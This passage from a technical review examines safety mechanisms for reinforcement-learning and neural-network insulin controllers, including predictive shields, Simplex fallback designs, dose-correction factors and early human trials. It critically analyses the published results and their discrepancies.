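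| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Change (points) | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
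| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

On new patients, time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points for seven of the eight algorithms. A 10-point drop means 2.4 more hours a day out of range. All seven had met the study's safety targets on the training patient (time in range above 80 percent and a risk index below 5), but none did on new patients. PCPO was the exception because it had never learned a useful policy.

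The results for the training patient also cover seven days, so the decline comes from the change of patient, not from the longer test. But the size of the decline partly reflects the choice to train on one patient. Kwon and colleagues argue that patient data are scarce in practice and mention that varying the conditions during training can make policies more robust. They did not test policies trained on several patients, which would be an obvious first remedy since the simulator used for training has 30 virtual patients.

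### A glucose forecast for each candidate dose

The shield needs a forecast of how each action would affect the particular patient. Kwon and colleagues built BA-NODE (basis-adaptive neural ordinary differential equation) to provide it. An encoder network compresses the recent history of glucose, insulin and carbohydrate into a hidden state. Several small networks then compute how fast that state is changing, and a standard numerical method adds up the changes step by step. This produces a set of possible glucose curves, called basis trajectories, up to two hours ahead.

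To adapt to a patient, the software finds the mixture of these curves that best fits stretches of the patient's recent data. The weights *w* minimize:

‖G*w* − *y*‖² + λ‖*w*‖²

G contains the basis trajectories for those stretches, *y* contains the changes in glucose that followed, and λ sets a penalty that keeps the weights small. Suppose one basis trajectory predicts that glucose will fall by 10 mg/dL after a certain dose and another predicts 30. If this patient's glucose tends to fall by 25, weights of 0.25 and 0.75 reproduce the response. The calculation has an exact solution, so the predictor can adapt during use without retraining its networks.

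### Penalties in place of prohibitions

The shield applies different rules depending on current glucose:

- Below 60 mg/dL, it steers the choice to a rescue snack of, for example, 15 grams of carbohydrate and blocks boluses. This rule uses no forecast.
- From 60 up to 80 mg/dL, it does not check forecasts at all.
- At 80 mg/dL and above, it takes the boluses that the policy rates most probable, pairs each with every meal level and forecasts glucose for each pair. It penalizes a pair if the forecast drops below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper threshold set somewhat below 180.
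- Between 70 and 180 mg/dL, it also penalizes all but the two lowest bolus levels, whatever the forecast.

If the check finds no risky candidate, it leaves the policy's probabilities as they are. Otherwise the new probabilities are:

shielded policy = softmax(log π + M)

Here π is the original probability of an action and M its penalty, which is 0 for an acceptable action and −5, −10 or −15 for a risky one. The softmax function rescales the results so they add up to 1. In effect, the shield multiplies a risky action's probability by e^M, about 0.0067 for a penalty of −5, and then rescales. With one risky and one acceptable action, the risky one keeps this much probability:

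| Original probability of the risky action | Penalty −5 | Penalty −10 | Penalty −15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7% | 0.005% | 0.00003% |
| 90% | 5.7% | 0.04% | 0.0003% |
| 99.99% | 98.5% | 31% | 0.3% |

The shield therefore rarely allows a dangerous dose if the policy gives it only a somewhat higher probability than other doses, but it may not stop one if the policy gives it a probability close to 1. Kwon and colleagues used separate validation data to choose a penalty for each algorithm.

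Penalties change the candidates' probabilities only if they differ between candidates, because rescaling cancels a penalty that every candidate receives. Taken literally, the published rules penalize every candidate equally whenever glucose is already high. At 200 mg/dL, for example, every forecast starts above the upper threshold, so every candidate gets the penalty. A bolus that would cause low glucose is then as likely to be chosen as it was before the penalty.

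Doses outside the candidate list receive no forecast and therefore no penalty, so they gain probability when the listed doses are penalized. If the policy gives them a combined probability of 0.1 percent, a penalty of −10 on every other dose raises their share to about 96 percent. The fixed bolus cap does not apply when glucose is above 180 mg/dL. A safer design would rank the candidates by predicted danger and prohibit any dose it had not checked.

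For the seven working algorithms, the shield intervened in 28 to 34 percent of decisions, or about 81 to 97 times a day. Many interventions probably changed nothing, since the simulator accepts at most one bolus an hour. The forecasts made the simulations 33 to 41 times slower, but this matters little when decisions are five minutes apart. If the longest reported running time covers a single seven-day run, each decision took about 0.2 seconds.

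### Gains by type of diabetes

The abstract reports gains of 13 to 14 percent in time in range for PPO-Lag and CPO, but those figures are for type 2 diabetes with a pump, where the shield did best. In type 1 diabetes, PPO-Lag gained 8.1 points and CPO gained 4.7.

| Result of adding the shield, all eight algorithms | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in time in range (points) | +4.5 | +7.8 | +4.4 |
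| Smallest and largest change (points) | −0.2 to +8.1 | +2.0 to +14.2 | +0.7 to +11.8 |
| Average change in risk index | −1.2 | −1.6 | −1.1 |
| Algorithms with more variable glucose | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Kwon and colleagues report an average gain of 6.08 points for type 1 diabetes, but the eight results in their table average 4.5. The average comes close to 6.08 only without CUP and PCPO, the two algorithms that got slightly worse.

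Variability here is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of glucose divided by its mean. In type 2 diabetes without a pump, it rose by 4.4 to 5.5 points for PPO-Lag, RCPO and TRPO-Lag. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to rescue snacks, which raise glucose abruptly, and consider it an acceptable trade-off for fewer lows. The appendix partly supports this view. For TRPO-Lag, low-glucose events fell from 20.8 to 14.0 percent, but high-glucose events rose from 0.7 to 3.6 percent.

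Each algorithm was trained only three times, so some averages are unreliable. In type 2 diabetes with a pump, RCPO's time in range with the shield was 84.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 10.5 points. CRPO produced the largest gain without a pump, 11.8 points, but the table lists its standard deviation as zero. Three training runs are unlikely to produce identical results, so this gain may come from a single run.

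The detailed tables in the appendix differ slightly from the main ones. Results without a shield are mostly 0.2 to 1.5 points higher in the appendix, which changes the gains from adding one. PPO-Lag's best gain becomes 13.6 points instead of 14.2, and two losses in type 1 diabetes, 0.2 points for CUP and 0.1 for PCPO, become gains of 0.5 and 0.3. Kwon and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. Including the training patient in the averages would produce a shift of about this size, though the appendix describes all of its patients as unseen. The discrepancy does not change the overall finding, but it makes changes of less than a point or two meaningless.

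The discrepancy also affects the size of the loss on new patients. The table reporting that loss gives CPO's time in range without a shield as 76.7 percent, but the appendix figures for the three conditions average 80.0 percent. CPO lost either 11 points or 7, depending on which figure is right.

### Comparison with a rule-based shield

Kwon and colleagues also built a shield from fixed rules, modeled partly on low-glucose suspension in pumps. Below 70 mg/dL, it forces a rescue snack and blocks boluses. When glucose is below 100 mg/dL and falling, it blocks boluses but does not force a snack. Above 250 mg/dL, it forces a correction bolus if less than 2 units of insulin from earlier boluses is still active.

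| Policy | Shield | Time in range | Risk index | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, type 1 | None | 81.7% | 4.8 | 12.4% | 0.3% |
| CPO, type 1 | Rule-based | 82.7% | 6.0 | 1.8% | 7.1% |
| CPO, type 1 | Predictive | 86.9% | 3.2 | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| PPO-Lag, type 1 | None | 78.7% | 5.5 | 13.3% | 2.0% |
| PPO-Lag, type 1 | Rule-based | 73.2% | 9.4 | 3.5% | 14.2% |
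| PPO-Lag, type 1 | Predictive | 85.8% | 3.9 | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| PPO-Lag, type 2 with pump | None | 80.1% | 4.9 | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| PPO-Lag, type 2 with pump | Rule-based | 72.6% | 8.2 | 3.7% | 10.4% |
| PPO-Lag, type 2 with pump | Predictive | 93.6% | 2.5 | 3.0% | 1.1% |

(The event percentages and time in range do not add up to 100, so the events are not simple shares of time.)

Across the appendix's 24 combinations of algorithm and condition, the rule-based shield reduced lows in 23, increased highs in 23 and worsened the risk index in 23. Lows were also rarer with it than with the predictive shield in 21 of the 24. A doctor worried mainly about severe hypoglycemia might therefore still consider the rules, although the predictive shield does better on the risk index, which already gives more weight to lows.

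In the appendix tables for type 1 diabetes, the predictive shield consistently reduced lows, but highs rose slightly for four of the eight algorithms, including PPO-Lag. The accompanying text incorrectly describes a consistent reduction in both.

The rules produced highs because they corrected too strongly in both directions. A forced bolus could cause a low, which triggered a rescue snack that raised glucose again. The amounts were also the same for patients of every size, as was the 2-unit limit on insulin from earlier boluses. By the formula Kwon and colleagues use to compute rewards, 15 grams of carbohydrate raise glucose by about 33 mg/dL in the study's average adult, who weighs 86 kilograms, and by about 79 mg/dL in its average child, who weighs 36 kilograms.

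These results are not evidence against low-glucose suspension in real pumps. Suspension stops basal insulin, which no shield in this study could do, and it never adds insulin or makes the patient eat.

Kwon and colleagues also tested the shield on simulated patients who followed only half of the recommendations. It still improved time in range, by 1.9 to 5.0 points. But the simulator makes a patient whose glucose is below 70 mg/dL eat whenever the policy recommends a meal. These patients may therefore have always eaten the rescue snack, even while ignoring half of the other recommendations, so the test probably does not represent someone asleep.

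The same test is another reason to be cautious about the main results. When patients followed every recommendation, CPO gained an average of 3.5 points across the three conditions, compared with an average of 7.8 in the main tables, and PPO-Lag gained 5.6, compared with 8.9. Kwon and colleagues picked the best-scoring penalty for each of these results, which should have made the gains larger.

### Why a poor policy defeats the shield

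PCPO kept glucose in range only about 37 percent of the time, even in the simulated patients it had trained on. The predictive shield barely helped PCPO on new patients. Among those with type 1 diabetes, time in range stayed at 35 percent and the risk index at 21.

The shield chooses among actions to which the policy already assigns high probability. If the most probable boluses are all bad, the forecasts can only identify the least bad one, and an acceptable but less probable dose may never get a forecast. A poorly trained policy can also assign a risky action such a high probability that a penalty barely lowers it. In the earlier table, a penalty of −5 lowers a risky action's probability only from 99.99 to 98.5 percent.

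Fixed rules don't have this weakness, because they can force an action even if the policy gives it a very low probability. Kwon and colleagues write that the rule-based shield can therefore do better with poor policies such as PCPO and CUP. In the appendix averages, the rules did better only for PCPO in type 2 diabetes without a pump, where time in range was 47.3 percent with the rules and 45.4 percent with the predictive shield. CUP did better with the predictive shield in all three conditions. CUP is also an odd example of a poor policy, since it had the highest time in range of all eight policies on the training patients.

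Neither shield made PCPO acceptable. KnowSafe, from the previous section, computes its own doses and can in principle protect a patient from a controller that is always wrong, but a filter on the policy's proposals can correct only occasional mistakes. A device that relied on such a filter would need a separate way to detect a consistently failing policy and another controller to take over.

### A guarantee with a condition

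Kwon and colleagues call a predictor (ε, α)-reliable if, for any action, the probability that the predictor overestimates glucose by more than ε anywhere in the forecast is at most α. They prove that if the shield uses such a predictor and its lower threshold is 70 + ε, any action it permits keeps glucose at or above 70 mg/dL for the whole forecast with a probability of at least 1 − α.

The proof takes two steps:

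1. With a probability of at least 1 − α, actual glucose is never more than ε below the prediction.
2. For a permitted action, the prediction never falls below 70 + ε, so actual glucose never falls below 70 + ε − ε = 70.

A similar argument applies to high glucose. With a threshold of 80 mg/dL, ε is 10. The proof is correct, but it depends entirely on the condition that the predictor is reliable, and Kwon and colleagues never measure α. They chose the margin of 10 mg/dL because it is about twice the predictor's typical error in their main accuracy test.

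The condition must hold for every action in every situation, which is much stricter than being right on average. Suppose the predictor overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL in 5 of 100 situations, and the shield permits a certain bolus in 10 of the 100. A prediction that is too high makes the bolus look safe, so all 5 errors could fall among those 10. Half of the permitted boluses would then be unsafe, even though the predictor was reliable in 95 percent of situations.

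The theorem also applies to a stricter shield than the one in the experiments. It covers only permitted actions, but the experimental shield gives risky actions finite penalties, so the policy can still choose them, and it doesn't check doses outside the candidate list. The forecast covers at most two hours, while insulin acts for three to five. In the earlier examples, each unit lowers the patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, spread evenly over four hours. If that patient takes a 2-unit bolus at 150 mg/dL, glucose falls to 100 after two hours and 50 after four, so the forecast check would pass the dose. The bolus cap might still discourage it if 2 units is above the two lowest levels.

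Kwon and colleagues switched off the forecast check between 60 and 80 mg/dL, where a small mistake matters most, because small prediction errors had caused repeated, unnecessary rescue snacks. The simulator covers part of this gap by rejecting boluses when glucose is below 70 mg/dL. Between 70 and 80, the policy can still recommend the lowest nonzero bolus without a penalty. If that bolus is half a unit, it lowers the same patient's glucose from 78 to 53 mg/dL. A rule against any bolus when glucose is below 80 mg/dL would close the gap without a forecast or extra snacks.

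### Forecast errors in new patients

In the main accuracy test, BA-NODE's forecasts were off by an average of 2.8 mg/dL over two hours. The predictor had trained on 15 days of simulated data and was tested on 5 more. A separate test in the appendix, on a set of unseen patients, produced much larger average errors:

| Average error (mg/dL) | Children | Adolescents | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 30.0 | 16.3 | 12.8 |
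| Type 2 with pump | 20.0 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| Type 2 without pump | 19.1 | 8.6 | 8.4 |

These figures include the adaptation to each patient, which reduced the errors by only 1 to 10 percent. For children with type 1 diabetes, the average error is three times the safety margin. If the errors followed a normal distribution centered on zero, the predictor would overestimate glucose by more than 10 mg/dL about 40 percent of the time in those children, 27 percent in adults with type 1 diabetes and 16 percent in adults with type 2 diabetes who use a pump. Since α includes overestimates at any point in the forecast, it would be higher than these percentages. The guarantee would then be too weak to be useful for the unseen patients the shield is supposed to protect.

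As with KnowSafe's predictors, errors tend to be larger on real patients' data. *Improved Methods for Mid-Term Blood Glucose Level Prediction* cites a neural network whose typical error for 24 patients was 2.11 mmol/L (about 38 mg/dL) when predicting two hours ahead.

The shield may have helped despite its poor predictor because a forecast can be far off and still rank the doses correctly. If it is 20 mg/dL too high for every dose, the threshold is in the wrong place, but the smallest dose still looks the least likely to cause low glucose. Some of the benefit may also have come from the bolus cap and the rescue rule, which need no forecast. Kwon and colleagues do not report results for a shield with only those two rules, so the predictor's contribution is unknown. Their tables also pool the three age groups, so they don't show whether the shield worked less well in children.

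### Predictors that reverse the effect of insulin

A predictor cannot rank doses correctly if it has learned that insulin raises glucose. Prendin and colleagues found this error in a network trained on one woman's data, as the previous section described. In *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics* (2020), Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton had already searched for it systematically in networks trained on clinical trial data.

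They trained three small networks to predict glucose 60 minutes ahead from the last 30 minutes of glucose readings and insulin doses. One was an ordinary network, another processed glucose and insulin separately before combining them, and a third added a constraint on the effect of insulin. Their typical errors were 46, 47 and 46 mg/dL, compared with 56 for assuming that glucose would not change.

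To test the effect of insulin on a network's glucose predictions, Kushner and colleagues gave two copies of the network the same inputs, except that one copy received up to 0.1 units more insulin at a single time. An optimization program then searched all plausible inputs, rather than a sample as in ordinary testing, for the largest difference between the two predictions. The network passes if extra insulin never raises predicted glucose.

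The two networks without the constraint failed. In the worst case, an extra 0.1 units of insulin raised predicted glucose by about 25 mg/dL, or 250 mg/dL per unit. The results were almost the same when the search used only glucose patterns from the trial, so the networks also failed on realistic inputs. In one of these patterns, glucose fell from 81 to 43 mg/dL in half an hour. With 0.21 units of insulin given 15 minutes before the last reading, the network predicted 181 mg/dL an hour later, and with 0.31 units it predicted 208 mg/dL.

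The likely cause is again the meal that follows a large bolus, because these networks received no meal data. *A Physiologically-Constrained Neural Network Digital Twin Framework for Replicating Glucose Dynamics*, a 2025 paper on simulated copies of patients, warns more generally that data-driven models can mistake patterns for causes unless their design includes constraints.

In a shield, this error would reverse the check. Suppose glucose is 95 mg/dL and falling. The predictor forecasts a minimum of 75 without a bolus and 85 with one, because it wrongly predicts that insulin raises glucose. The shield would then penalize giving no insulin and permit the bolus. Measuring the predictor's accuracy on recorded data might not expose the problem, because the recordings show only what followed the doses patients received, and the shield has to compare those with doses they didn't receive.

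BA-NODE is partly protected because its inputs include carbohydrate and the next scheduled meal. But its training data came from a CPO policy that also had information about upcoming meals and could time boluses to them, so the effects of insulin and meals may still be hard to separate. Kwon and colleagues don't describe constraining or testing the direction of insulin's effect.

The constrained network shows that such a guarantee need not reduce accuracy. Kushner and colleagues required every weight leading from an insulin input to be zero or negative and all later weights on the same paths to be zero or positive. During training, the software reset to zero any weight that broke this rule. As a result, more insulin can never raise the prediction, whatever the other inputs are.

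A network can satisfy the constraint while underestimating insulin's effect or even ignoring insulin completely. In a shield, a network that ignored insulin would give the same forecast for a bolus of 1 unit and one of 10. Engineers would therefore also need to check that the predicted fall in glucose per unit of insulin is at least as large as the patient's known response.

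## Neural insulin controllers with a simpler controller in reserve

When a policy is as poor as PCPO in the previous section, another controller has to take over. The Simplex architecture, a control design from the 1990s, provides one. It has three parts:

- The advanced controller performs well, but nobody has verified that it is safe.
- The baseline controller performs less well but is simple enough to verify.
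- The decision module checks each command from the advanced controller and hands control to the baseline controller if the command is too dangerous.

In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2020) use a neural network as the advanced controller. They add a rule for returning control to the network, which they retrain after each failure.

### The switching condition

Before allowing a command from the neural controller, the decision module has to check whether the baseline controller could still keep the patient safe afterward. Insulin takes hours to work, so a module that checked only the next glucose value would act too late.

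Let *f*(*s*, *a*) be the state that follows state *s* under command *a*, and let β(*s*) be the baseline controller's command. The recoverable region *R* is the largest set of states with these two properties:

1. No state in *R* is unsafe.
2. If *s* is in *R*, then *f*(*s*, β(*s*)) is also in *R*.

The decision module allows the network's command *a* only if *f*(*s*, *a*) is in *R*. Suppose the patient starts in *R*. If the command passes the check, the next state is in *R*. If it fails, the baseline controller acts instead, and the second property guarantees that the next state is in *R*. The patient therefore never leaves *R* and never reaches an unsafe state.

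The patient from the earlier examples illustrates what this check adds. Glucose is steady at 100 mg/dL on 1 unit of basal insulin per hour, each extra unit lowers it by 50 mg/dL, and every dose acts evenly over four hours. The network commands a bolus, and the baseline controller then stops the pump.

| Bolus | Glucose after 5 minutes (mg/dL) | Lowest glucose (mg/dL) | Time of lowest glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
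| 1 unit | 99 | 94 | 1 hour |
| 2 units | 98 | 75 | 2 hours |
| 3 units | 97 | 44 | 3 hours |

After five minutes, the three doses look almost the same. With a safety limit of 72 mg/dL, withholding basal insulin offsets enough of the 2-unit bolus's effect to make it recoverable, but not enough of the 3-unit bolus's.

The proof assumes that the decision module has the patient's true state and correctly predicts how it will change. If each unit lowered this patient's glucose by 65 mg/dL instead of 50, the 2-unit bolus would take it to 68, below the limit. Phan and colleagues note that the module can instead compute all the states the patient might reach in the next step and switch to the simpler controller if any of them is outside *R*. This is safer, but if the patient's possible responses vary widely, the module would reject many useful doses.

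### Zero insulin as the reserve controller

In the insulin study by Phan and colleagues, the baseline controller always sets insulin to zero, the strongest action a pump can take against low glucose. Their safe glucose range is 4 to 11 mmol/L (72 to 198 mg/dL), but the switching condition covers only values below 4. Including values above 11 would have left no recoverable states, because a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin will eventually exceed any upper limit.

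The safety guarantee therefore covers only low glucose. A network that gave far too little insulin would never trigger a switch.

Zero insulin is also unsuitable as a permanent fallback. In early Simplex systems, the advanced controller stayed off until a person turned it back on. An insulin pump that delivered no insulin until then would put the patient at risk of ketoacidosis within hours, so the pump needs either a way to switch back automatically or a better reserve controller.

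Returning to the preset basal rate would avoid ketoacidosis but make the recoverable region much smaller. If basal delivery continued, a bolus of more than about 0.56 units would push the example patient's glucose below 72 mg/dL, compared with about 2.1 units if the pump stopped. A conventional algorithm that suspends delivery before a predicted low and resumes it afterward would be a better compromise, though its recoverable region would be harder to calculate.

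### When to switch back

The simplest rule would return control to the network as soon as its next command was recoverable. But if the network kept commanding too much insulin, the device could alternate between the two controllers every few minutes, blocking a dose, waiting until a little insulin had worn off, and then allowing another. The patient would stay at the edge of the recoverable region, where the predicted low is barely above the limit and a small error in the prediction leads to hypoglycemia.

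Phan and colleagues therefore require a margin before the network regains control. In the insulin study, the software simulates the network and the patient together and returns control only if the network would not trigger another switch within the next 10 time steps. (In a study of a small rover, they instead require a minimum distance from obstacles.) They report that the exact margin had little effect on the system's behavior.

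A stricter rule leaves the patient without insulin for longer. If the network consistently overdoses, it may not pass the simulation until glucose has risen enough to make its doses recoverable. Glucose could then swing between high levels under the baseline controller and falls toward the limit under the network. Capping the time insulin can stay at zero, then returning to the preset basal rate or sounding an alarm, would reduce this risk.

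### Retraining after a failure

While the baseline controller is in charge, the network keeps proposing doses, but the pump does not deliver them. The software simulates what each proposed dose would have done and uses the result to train the network by reinforcement learning. Unrecoverable doses incur a penalty, which should make the network less likely to propose them again.

The penalty matters because a network that trains behind a filter may never learn to avoid dangerous commands. Phan and colleagues showed this with a simulated pendulum that a controller had to balance. In one experiment, they replaced each unrecoverable command with a safe one and trained networks only on the replacements. These networks issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while networks penalized for their own unrecoverable commands issued none.

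For the insulin study, Phan and colleagues deliberately stopped the initial training early, after 107,000 steps, so that the network would perform poorly. They then ran it with the decision module on 10,000 simulated trajectories with random starting states. The baseline controller had to take over in 250 of the first 400 trajectories and in none after that. They also compared the network before and after retraining on another 1,000 starting states, without the baseline controller:

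| Result | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unrecoverable command | 1,000 | 0 |
| Average length of run (maximum 500 steps) | 217 | 500 |
| Average total reward | 824 | 2,402 |

Total reward was 2.9 times as high after retraining, but much of the increase came from longer runs, since each run ended at the first unrecoverable command. Reward per step rose about 27 percent, from 3.8 to 4.8. The results do not include time in range.

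Phan and colleagues also report only 61 updates, which is puzzling. They write that the network is updated at every step under the baseline controller, so 250 takeovers should have produced at least 250.

A more important limitation is that the same model represented the patient, checked the doses and predicted the effects of doses the pump never delivered. In a real patient, an error in the model would affect both the check and the retraining. If the model underestimated the effect of insulin, the decision module would allow some dangerous doses and the software would reward the network for proposing them. Phan and colleagues leave differences between the model and the real system to future work.

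Retraining can also make a controller temporarily worse. In the rover study, 71,000 updates reduced the number of runs with an unrecoverable command from 100 to 8 per 1,000, but after the first 20,000 updates the average reward was lower than before retraining. The number of runs that timed out before the rover reached its target rose from 35 to 50 after 50,000 updates, then fell to 22. An insulin pump that retrained itself would dose its patient using such intermediate versions of the controller.

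Retraining on faulty data is another risk. If an infusion set leaks, glucose stays high despite large doses, and a network that retrained on that episode could learn that the patient needs more insulin. It would then overdose the patient once the set was replaced. Retraining outside the device would let engineers test each new version before patients receive it, though the network would adapt more slowly.

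### A correction factor after a learned dose

A fallback of zero insulin is at least independent of the network it replaces, whereas other designs only adjust the learned controller's dose. Zhao and colleagues combined two such safety measures in their 2025 reinforcement-learning controller, which they call "proactive guidance + reactive correction". The controller computes a dose from the past hour of glucose readings, without meal information.

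The proactive part is the reward during training:

reward = *k* × (1 − risk / 180)²

The factor *k* is 1 when glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL, 0 when it is below 50, and 0.5 otherwise. With the risk function given earlier, the reward stays between about 0.92 and 1 within the target range, then drops to 0.46 just outside it. The reward is 0.40 at 54 mg/dL and 0.38 at 250 mg/dL, so training slightly favors serious hypoglycemia over high glucose that is unlikely to cause immediate harm.

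The reactive part multiplies the controller's dose by a coefficient before the pump delivers it:

coefficient = (*G* / 112.5) × (*G* / *G*prev)²

*G* is the latest glucose reading and *G*prev the one before it. Below 80 mg/dL, the coefficient is zero. The module also reduces doses at night, with coefficients of 0.8 in the evening and 0.6 before 3 a.m. The simulator advances in three-minute steps, so the formula gives these values during the day:

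| Latest reading (mg/dL) | Reading 3 minutes earlier | Dose multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 250 | 2.22 |
| 180 | 174 | 1.71 |
| 130 | 136 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 104 | 0.82 |
| 79 | Any | 0 |

The coefficient often increases the dose, which is unusual for a safety module. In the third row, glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute and would reach 70 in half an hour. Basal-IQ would stop the pump, but the formula increases the dose by 6 percent. The formula also leaves out insulin on board, so it can more than double a dose soon after the patient has received a lot of insulin.

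Zhao and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of 30 virtual patients and tested it on the same patient for 10 days. Median time in range was 87.5 percent, and the lowest was 76.7 percent. Median time below 70 mg/dL was 0.75 percent, and no patient's glucose fell below 50 mg/dL or rose above 300 mg/dL. A conventional controller that received meal information kept glucose in range 76.5 percent of the time and below range 2.9 percent of the time.

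The largest dose the controller chose in these tests was 0.52 units, so even doubling it may not have been dangerous. The pump in the simulator could deliver up to 30 units, and neither part of the safety mechanism sets a lower maximum. Zhao and colleagues do not report results without the correction, so it is unclear how much it contributed to safety. Each policy also needed more than 4,000 simulated days of training, or over a decade, which would be impossible with a real patient.

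Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* that this correction cannot prevent danger because it responds only to the current reading and trend. They add a filter, similar to the predictive shield in the previous section, that simulates doses over the next 30 minutes. If every simulated sequence of doses is unsafe, a reserve controller takes over. In simulated adults, time in range was 72.5 percent, 2.5 percent higher than with their baseline model.

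The reserve controller depends on the learned controller, because it multiplies the learned controller's dose by a coefficient that Huang and colleagues base on earlier work. If that dose is ten times too high, a coefficient of 0.5 still leaves it five times too high. The 30-minute forecast also covers a much shorter period than a recoverability check. The filter would allow the 3-unit bolus in the earlier example because glucose falls only to about 83 mg/dL after half an hour, but glucose would later reach 44 mg/dL even with the pump stopped.

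The paper also gives conflicting definitions of an unsafe simulated sequence. One passage sets the limit at 54 mg/dL, while another uses a lower limit of 70 mg/dL and an upper limit of 250. A limit of 54 would allow forecasts that are already well into hypoglycemia.

### Neural networks that copy a conventional controller

The neural networks that have delivered insulin to people, unlike these policies, learned by imitating a conventional algorithm from the University of Virginia that predicts glucose and solves an optimization problem every five minutes. In *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control*, Castillo, Pryor and colleagues (2025) ran this algorithm on 100 virtual patients for 4.5 million simulated days. This produced about 1.3 billion examples of patient states and the corresponding doses, which they used to train networks to reproduce the doses.

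Common states dominate such data, so a network can be accurate on average and still perform poorly in rare states. Castillo and colleagues therefore discard an example if the dataset already contains a very similar one. Their measure of similarity includes the dose as well as the patient's state. When they compared only the states, the dose in the nearest remaining example could differ from the correct dose by as much as 303 milliunits per minute, or about 1.5 units over a five-minute cycle. Including the dose reduced the largest difference to about 0.03 units. Networks trained on datasets reduced this way were about four times as accurate as those trained on the raw data.

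The original algorithm limits how much insulin it can deliver and how quickly the rate can change. A network trained on its doses will usually stay within these limits, but it isn't guaranteed to in an unfamiliar state. A fixed cap between the network and the pump would enforce the maximum dose, but it wouldn't prevent a moderate dose at the wrong time.

These networks can also adapt without retraining. If the original algorithm has settings that change over time or between patients, Castillo and colleagues make them inputs to the network. Engineers can then test one fixed network over the full range of settings, which isn't possible if each device modifies its own network during use.

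### The trials in people

The FDA granted two of these networks an Investigational Device Exemption, which allows researchers to test an unapproved device on people. Kovatchev's group tested the first, the Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP), in the hotel trial described earlier. A second trial tested the miniature network, which is part of a system called AIDANET. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) gives the main results.

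| | NAP | AIDANET |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 15 adults | 6 adults |
| Time on the network | About 20 hours in a hotel | 7 days in everyday life |
| Comparison | The original algorithm | Each patient's usual treatment |
| Time in range, network vs. comparison | 86.1% vs. 87.3% | 66.4% vs. 63.3% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL, network vs. comparison | 1.9% vs. 1.8% | 1.6% vs. 0.9% |
| Serious adverse events | None | None |

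The NAP trial is mainly evidence that the neural network accurately copied the original algorithm. Rodrigues and colleagues report that, when both ran on the same inputs during the trial, their insulin rates differed by an average of 0.031 units per hour, or about 3 percent for a patient who needs 1 unit per hour. The trial protocol, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), lists three earlier trials of the original algorithm, so there was already some evidence for the doses the network was supposed to reproduce. It classes both versions as investigational devices. The trial was open-label, and its registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Neural Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, lists 18 hours on each algorithm, while the university lists 20.

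The AIDANET trial is closer to everyday use. The system normally works without meal announcements, but participants announced meals in a different way on each of two days. Time in range was 70.5 percent with a simplified meal dose, compared with 57.1 percent when they counted carbohydrates. One day per method in six people is too little data to show which is better. The increase in time below 70 mg/dL, from about 13 to 23 minutes a day, could also be due to chance.

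Like the NAP trial, the AIDANET trial was too small to rule out rare dangerous commands. Even if none of its roughly 12,000 commands was dangerous, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the true rate would be one in 4,000, or about one every two weeks, assuming such commands occur at random.

Rodrigues and colleagues describe no separate software limit between the network and the pump in either trial. They mention remote safety monitoring in the AIDANET trial, and participants first spent about 36 hours at a hotel, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of a Smaller Network Version of AIDANET (MiniNET)*. In the NAP trial, the investigators called for external safety supervision of neural networks.

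In another trial in the review, a learned monitor guarded conventional controllers, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Jacobs and colleagues compared two exercise-aware systems, both of which used an LSTM network to predict low glucose and suspend insulin. Over 76 hours, patients spent about 1 percent of the time below 70 mg/dL with either system. Because both groups had the same monitor, the trial cannot show whether the monitor prevented any episodes of low glucose.

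PEPPER, which recommends mealtime doses for patients to accept or reject, provides the clearest figures on how often a limit changes a dose. Its safety limits restricted a median of 5 percent of recommendations, or about one every five days at four recommendations a day. Time in range was 62.5 percent with PEPPER and 58.4 percent with a standard dose calculator, but the difference was not statistically significant.

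The review does not describe any of its seven trials as a test of a reinforcement-learning controller that operates a pump. AIDANET trials have continued, however. *A Randomized Parallel Clinical Trial of AIDANET, an Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm*, listed on TrialX, is a home trial that was recruiting adults in 2026. *Safety and Feasibility Testing of AIDANET in Children Age 6-13 Years*, listed by UCSF, is a study in children. Neither listing specifies whether the trial uses the neural-network version of AIDANET.

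When a network copies a conventional controller, the original algorithm can serve as the reserve. The device could run both and use the original dose whenever the two differ by more than a set amount. This would catch copying errors but not mistakes in the original algorithm. However, Castillo and colleagues estimate that solving the original optimization problem takes at least 110 kilobytes of working memory, compared with about 1 kilobyte for their network. They used a network to avoid that computation. A phone could run the original algorithm, but the pump would lose this protection whenever the connection failed. A reinforcement-learning policy has no original to compare with, so its reserve controller must be designed and tested for safety separately.

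## A verified safety system for automated anesthesia

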